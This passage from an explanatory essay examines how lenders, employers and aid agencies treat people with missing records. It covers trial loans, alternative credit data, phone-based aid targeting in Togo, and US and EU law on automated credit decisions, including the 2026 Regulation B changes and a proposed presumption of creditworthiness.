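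Nobody has run the exploring model live in this company. If it selected 50 theatre graduates for interview and recruiters had interviewed only five of them, it could learn from only those five. The main measure of an applicant's quality was whether the company hired them, and there was little data on how people performed afterwards. Every job required a degree, so the results are weak evidence about people with Marta's history.

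The exploring model gives applicants a larger bonus the further their traits are from the average in the training data, with more weight on traits that rarely vary. If software fills Marta's blanks with averages, her application looks typical and her bonus shrinks, although the employer knows very little about her. An indicator for missing values would keep the blanks visible, and her bonus would be large if few earlier applicants had the same blanks.

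### Who pays for a failed trial

A failed interview takes an hour or two of the employer's staff time and an afternoon of the applicant's. A failed loan does much more harm. Of the 1,967 loans that Monedo approved at random in its trial, 66 per cent fell at least three months behind. The trial gave Monedo better data but left about 1,300 people with debts they were struggling to repay.

A smaller trial can still be useful. A lender needs roughly 185 loans, of which about 26 would fail, to estimate a default rate of about 14 per cent to within 5 points either way. The lender can reduce the harm by making the loans small. If people defaulted at the same rate, loans a tenth of the size would cut the expected loss on the 100 borrowers with blank histories in the earlier example from $1,950 to $195. But borrowers who repay $100 may not repay $1,000, so the lender would have to raise the amounts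 gradually to find out.

The lender could also agree not to report a failed trial loan to the credit bureaus. The failure then wouldn't hurt the borrower's chances with other lenders, but those lenders would know less about her. If the lender reported only successes, people would soon learn that a missing trial result meant failure.

Even a well-designed trial may not be worthwhile for a single lender, because its competitors can lend to the successful borrowers once they have a record. Pallais found the same problem with first jobs. Lenders could share the cost of trials through a common fund, or a government could pay for them.

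### Adding other records

A lender may not need a trial approval if there is evidence about the applicant outside the credit file. Such "alternative data" include rent, phone bills, bank transactions, education and online behaviour. *Give Me Some Credit!* (Bradford, 2023), a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City briefing, describes several scores built from these data. FICO Score XD, introduced in 2016, uses phone, cable and utility payments and public records. In a pilot with large lenders, it could score most applicants who previously had no score, and as many as half of applicants got at least 620, a common minimum for loans.

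Bank transactions may be the most useful addition, because they show money coming in as well as going out. *Credit Invisibility and Alternative Data* (2019), a brief by the advocacy group National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), says they can show whether a person can afford a loan and whether she has recovered from a shock such as losing a job. The same records can also help a debt collector time a withdrawal for the day her wages arrive. NCLC warns that the companies that collect the data may keep access longer than customers expect.

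Each new kind of record creates a new blank for people who lack it. Experian Boost lets people add up to two years of on-time bill payments to their file at the credit bureau Experian. When Bradford wrote, the service accepted rent only if the tenant paid online through certain property managers or payment platforms. Rent paid by cash, cheque or a payment app such as Zelle didn't count. Marta pays her rent on time but would gain nothing from that part of the service. A young person who saves money by living with his parents has no rent to report.

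### Who gains and who loses in US lending

*Invisible Primes* studies a large US online lending platform that uses education, employment and other non-traditional data. The platform approves between 15 and 30 per cent of the low-score applicants whom traditional models reject, and offers them lower rates. People with thin files and low scores who are unlikely to default benefit most. For them, the new data matter more than the sophistication of the model, which helps more when the credit file is long. The study also finds that greater access to credit improved borrowers' later finances.

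These results are encouraging for people whose education or job is a better guide than their credit file, but less so for Marta, who has no employer. The headline figure covers applicants with low scores, so it doesn't show how many people with no score would benefit.

Records of distress can have the opposite effect. *Borrowers in the Shadows* examines the effect of buying data on payday loans and similar credit at six US car-loan companies between 2014 and 2018. Guttman-Kenney (2025) explains in his slides on the study, *Discussion of "Borrowers in the Shadows"*, that people who appeared in the data then paid higher interest rates. Having used such credit at all was more informative than how they had repaid it. Someone who repaid every instalment of a payday loan on time could therefore pay a higher rate once lenders saw the loan.

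According to the study, almost everyone in the data became worse off and most found credit harder to get. Guttman-Kenney isn't convinced that credit became harder to get, since the number of loans to these people didn't fall. He also points out that the effect on interest rates took at least 12 months to appear, so something else may have changed at the lenders. The study is better evidence of higher interest rates than of fewer loans, partly because it couldn't follow rejected applicants to see whether they borrowed elsewhere.

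A blank in these data can be a good sign, because it suggests that the person hasn't needed emergency credit. Marta could benefit if the lender checked the payday-loan files and found nothing, though the search wouldn't show any money she owed her cousin.

Whether new records hurt people who already have scores depends on how lenders use the records. Suppose a power company starts reporting the payments of 1,000 customers. Of the 120 without a score, 90 pay on time and gain. Of the 880 with one, 88 pay a large winter bill a month late and lose points. If lenders used the power bills only to score people who had no score, the 90 would still gain and the 88 would lose nothing. NCLC favours this "second chance" approach. It notes that most gas and electricity companies report only seriously overdue accounts, and that monthly reporting could undermine state rules protecting vulnerable people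 from being cut off in winter.

Federal Reserve staff estimate that 63 million US adults have subprime scores and another 38 million have scores just below prime. The staff list both groups, along with the 32 million adults who have no score, among the people most likely to benefit from alternative data. But the data could also hurt people with low scores, who may have late bills that lenders can't currently see.

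Adding only favourable records gives limited protection against this. Experian designed Boost so that new data can't lower a person's Boost score, but if most people with good records add them, lenders may start to think worse of those who don't, including people like Marta who have nothing Boost would accept.

### Phone records and aid in Togo

Governments can use alternative data too. During the pandemic in 2020, Togo had no register of household incomes that it could use to find its poorest people. It worked with researchers and the charity GiveDirectly to extend a cash programme called Novissi to rural areas. The researchers used satellite images and other data to find the 100 poorest cantons (small administrative districts), then used phone records to find the poorest people there.

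The method resembles a proxy means test, but it uses phone records instead of housing and possessions, such as roofs and radios. The researchers surveyed several thousand phone users to estimate how poor they were, then trained a machine-learning model to predict poverty from patterns in calls, texts and mobile-money use. The model could score millions of other subscribers without home visits. The programme paid people whose estimated consumption was below $1.25 a day.

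*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) found that the approach reduced exclusion errors by 4 to 21 per cent compared with the geographic methods the government had considered. These reductions are relative, so if a geographic rule had missed half of the eligible people, the phone model would still have missed 40 to 48 per cent. The phone model made 9 to 35 per cent more exclusion errors than methods that would have needed a full national register of households. Togo had no such register, so the phone model was a reasonable choice in an emergency, but it would be a weaker choice for a government with time to build one.

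A person without a phone has no call history to score, and although she may be able to register with a borrowed phone, that doesn't give her a call history. In a 2018–19 survey, about 85 per cent of Togolese households had a phone, but only about 65 per cent of individuals did. A test of the model's accuracy among phone users leaves out everyone else. If a fifth of eligible people have no phone and the model misses 40 per cent of the rest, the programme misses 52 per cent of all eligible people (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52). An agency that uses phone data therefore needs to offer another way to apply, such as through a village office, and should count the people who use it.

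### The surveillance objection

The sociologist Tamara Nopper disputes the assumption that being visible to lenders is a benefit. In *Credit Scoring and the Risk of Inclusion*, a statement to a US congressional committee, she warns of "compulsory visibility" and a "visibility penalty". People credit bureaus have overlooked, many of them Black, Hispanic or poor, would have to expose more of their lives to a system that may then use the information against them. A decision about which bill to pay late would become a permanent fact about them. She also argues that more data would mainly benefit the companies that sell it.

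Consent only partly resolves this. Marta can refuse to connect her bank account, but she doesn't have much of a choice if refusing leaves her no chance of a loan. On the other hand, rejecting her for lack of data also harms her, and some people would gladly show six years of mobile-money payments to get a loan. A lender can limit the intrusion by asking only for the records it needs to answer a specific question, such as whether her takings cover the repayments, and deleting them after the decision. Scanning her contacts or social media is much harder to defend, because she can't change other people's behaviour.

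### Reasons and evidence under US law

US lenders must follow Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the minimum score isn't enough. The regulation's sample form includes "no credit file" and "limited credit experience" among the reasons a lender can tick, so a lender can comply by telling Marta that her record is missing. The lender doesn't have to say how many points she lost because of the missing record or what she could send instead.

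If an application is incomplete, the lender can send a notice that lists what is missing and sets a reasonable deadline. If the applicant doesn't reply, the lender owes her no further notice. An applicant who is asked for payslips that don't exist can therefore lose her application without receiving a refusal or a reason.

Another part of Regulation B bears more directly on missing records. In the early 1970s, lenders and credit bureaus often filed a married couple's accounts under the husband's name alone. A woman who divorced or lost her husband could find that she had no credit history after years of making the payments. The regulation now requires lenders that report a shared account to do so in a way that gives both spouses a history. A lender that considers credit history must also consider, if the applicant asks:

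- any information she presents suggesting that the history doesn't accurately reflect her creditworthiness
- the history of an account in her husband's or former husband's name, if she can show that it reflects her own creditworthiness.

This duty helps only applicants who know about it and ask, and the lender must consider their evidence but need not accept it. It is less clear how the first part of the duty applies to someone with no history. Marta could argue that an empty file misrepresents six years of repaying her cousin, and a lender could reply that it considered no history that could be inaccurate. Still, a fully automated system with no way to receive such evidence would struggle to comply whenever the duty applies, so the lender needs a route to a human reviewer.

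US law doesn't otherwise protect people who lack a credit file. Cuttino (2025) explains in the law review article *Presumption of Creditworthiness* that credit bureaus have no duty to create a record and that being unscored is not a protected characteristic. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people dispute false entries, but this doesn't help people who have no entries.

### The end of disparate-impact liability under ECOA

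Until 2026, Regulation B also recognised disparate impact. A lender could be liable for a neutral policy that disproportionately excluded a protected group, unless the policy met a legitimate business need that a less harmful policy couldn't reasonably meet. A rule refusing everyone without a score was an obvious candidate for such a claim, because Black and Hispanic adults are more likely to be unscored. But Cuttino found no precedent for one.

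In November 2025 the CFPB proposed to end this liability. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and published the final rule unchanged on 22 April 2026, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). Disparate impact is also called the effects test, and Regulation B now states that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies", according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026).

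The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Two advocacy groups and two companies had sued in May (National Fair Housing Alliance, *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al*, 2026) but didn't ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the final brief is due on 12 January 2027 and expects the losing side to appeal. Lenders must follow the revised rule unless a court sets it aside.

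Intentional discrimination remains illegal under the Act, but lenders have one less reason to look for a design that excludes fewer people. A lender can now keep a strict minimum-score rule without checking whom it excludes, whereas under the old test the lender might have had to explain why it hadn't tried bank records or a second score.

### What EU law requires

EU law gives more attention to how a lender reached its decision. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people rights against decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. In February 2025 the court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles used to reach the result, and that a mathematical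 formula alone isn't enough.

A newer consumer credit directive, which was due to apply from 20 November 2026, gives loan applicants more rights when a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness. They can ask for human intervention, an explanation and a review of the decision, and can give their own point of view. Lenders must base the assessment on relevant information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and may not take it from social networks. Marta could use the review to describe her stall and her cousin's loans. As in the United States, the lender would have to hear her but could still refuse the loan.

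The EU's AI Act classes most systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, along with many used for hiring and public benefits. The duties for high-risk systems include checking training data for relevant gaps and arranging human oversight, both of which bear on missing records. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. A lender can rely on the later date only if that amendment is in force.

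### A presumption of creditworthiness

None of these laws requires a lender to approve someone because it has no evidence against her. Lenders usually treat people without a score much like people with a bad one. Cuttino proposes that they instead presume first-time borrowers are willing to repay.

Her proposal separates willingness to repay from ability. Applicants would still have to show that they could afford the loan, through income, savings or cash flow. Lenders could count missed rent payments against them, but not the lack of a rent record. Applicants would get terms similar to those for people with "good" to "very good" scores for at least a year, after which the lender could adjust the terms to their new record. Marta would no longer have to prove that she repays her debts, but she would still have to prove her income, which could be difficult because her customers pay cash.

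Cuttino suggests setting this up through special purpose credit programmes, which US law allows for groups that would otherwise struggle to get credit. Alternatively, Congress could ban refusals based only on a missing score. She would also stop employers, landlords and insurers from using credit scores. The April 2026 rule has made special purpose programmes harder to set up. It bars for-profit lenders from defining them by certain protected characteristics, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* says the rule practically eliminates for-profit programmes for underserved groups. A programme for people without scores needn't mention race or sex, so it may be more likely to survive.

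Other countries show that a missing credit history need not count as a bad one. In the Netherlands and Spain, lenders look mainly for records of missed payments, and an applicant with none starts in a good position. In France and Japan, banks give more weight to income and their own relationship with the customer. Cuttino notes that these countries often have lower default rates than the United States on some kinds of loan, but accepts that differences in welfare, culture and household debt make the comparison weak evidence of what would happen if US lenders changed how they treat a missing history.

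The hardest objection concerns the cost of defaults. Cuttino replies that the odds favour repayment and that about half of the 32 million unscored adults may be at least "fair" risks. Neither point shows that lending to all of them would pay. If 60 per cent of a group repay, the odds favour repayment, but the lender in the earlier example would lose $195 per loan:

0.6 × $75 − 0.4 × $600 = −$195

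It would break even only if eight borrowers repaid for every one who defaulted. Checking that applicants can afford the loan would raise the share who repay, and so would better terms if expensive loans cause some defaults, but nobody has tested how much either would help. Cuttino suggests that lenders treat the remaining loss as an investment in future customers or as a duty that comes with their federal privileges, or that the government pay for it.

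Lenders could also respond by leaving the market. Cuttino points to a US law capping interest rates on loans to military personnel, which was not followed by the credit shortage critics had predicted. That law covers about 4.5 million service members and relatives, far fewer than the 32 million people without scores. It also doesn't require lenders to lend to people they know little about, so its success is only modest evidence for the presumption.

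Easier credit can also hurt borrowers, so Cuttino keeps the affordability test. In a 2026 Jotwell review, Luke Herrine finds her case convincing and values the proposal partly because it wouldn't make people give up more privacy to get a first loan. But a lender that doesn't collect more data must pass the cost of its mistakes to its other customers or to taxpayers. A trial of the presumption, using small loans and public money to cover losses, would show how large that cost is before a law required every lender to bear it.
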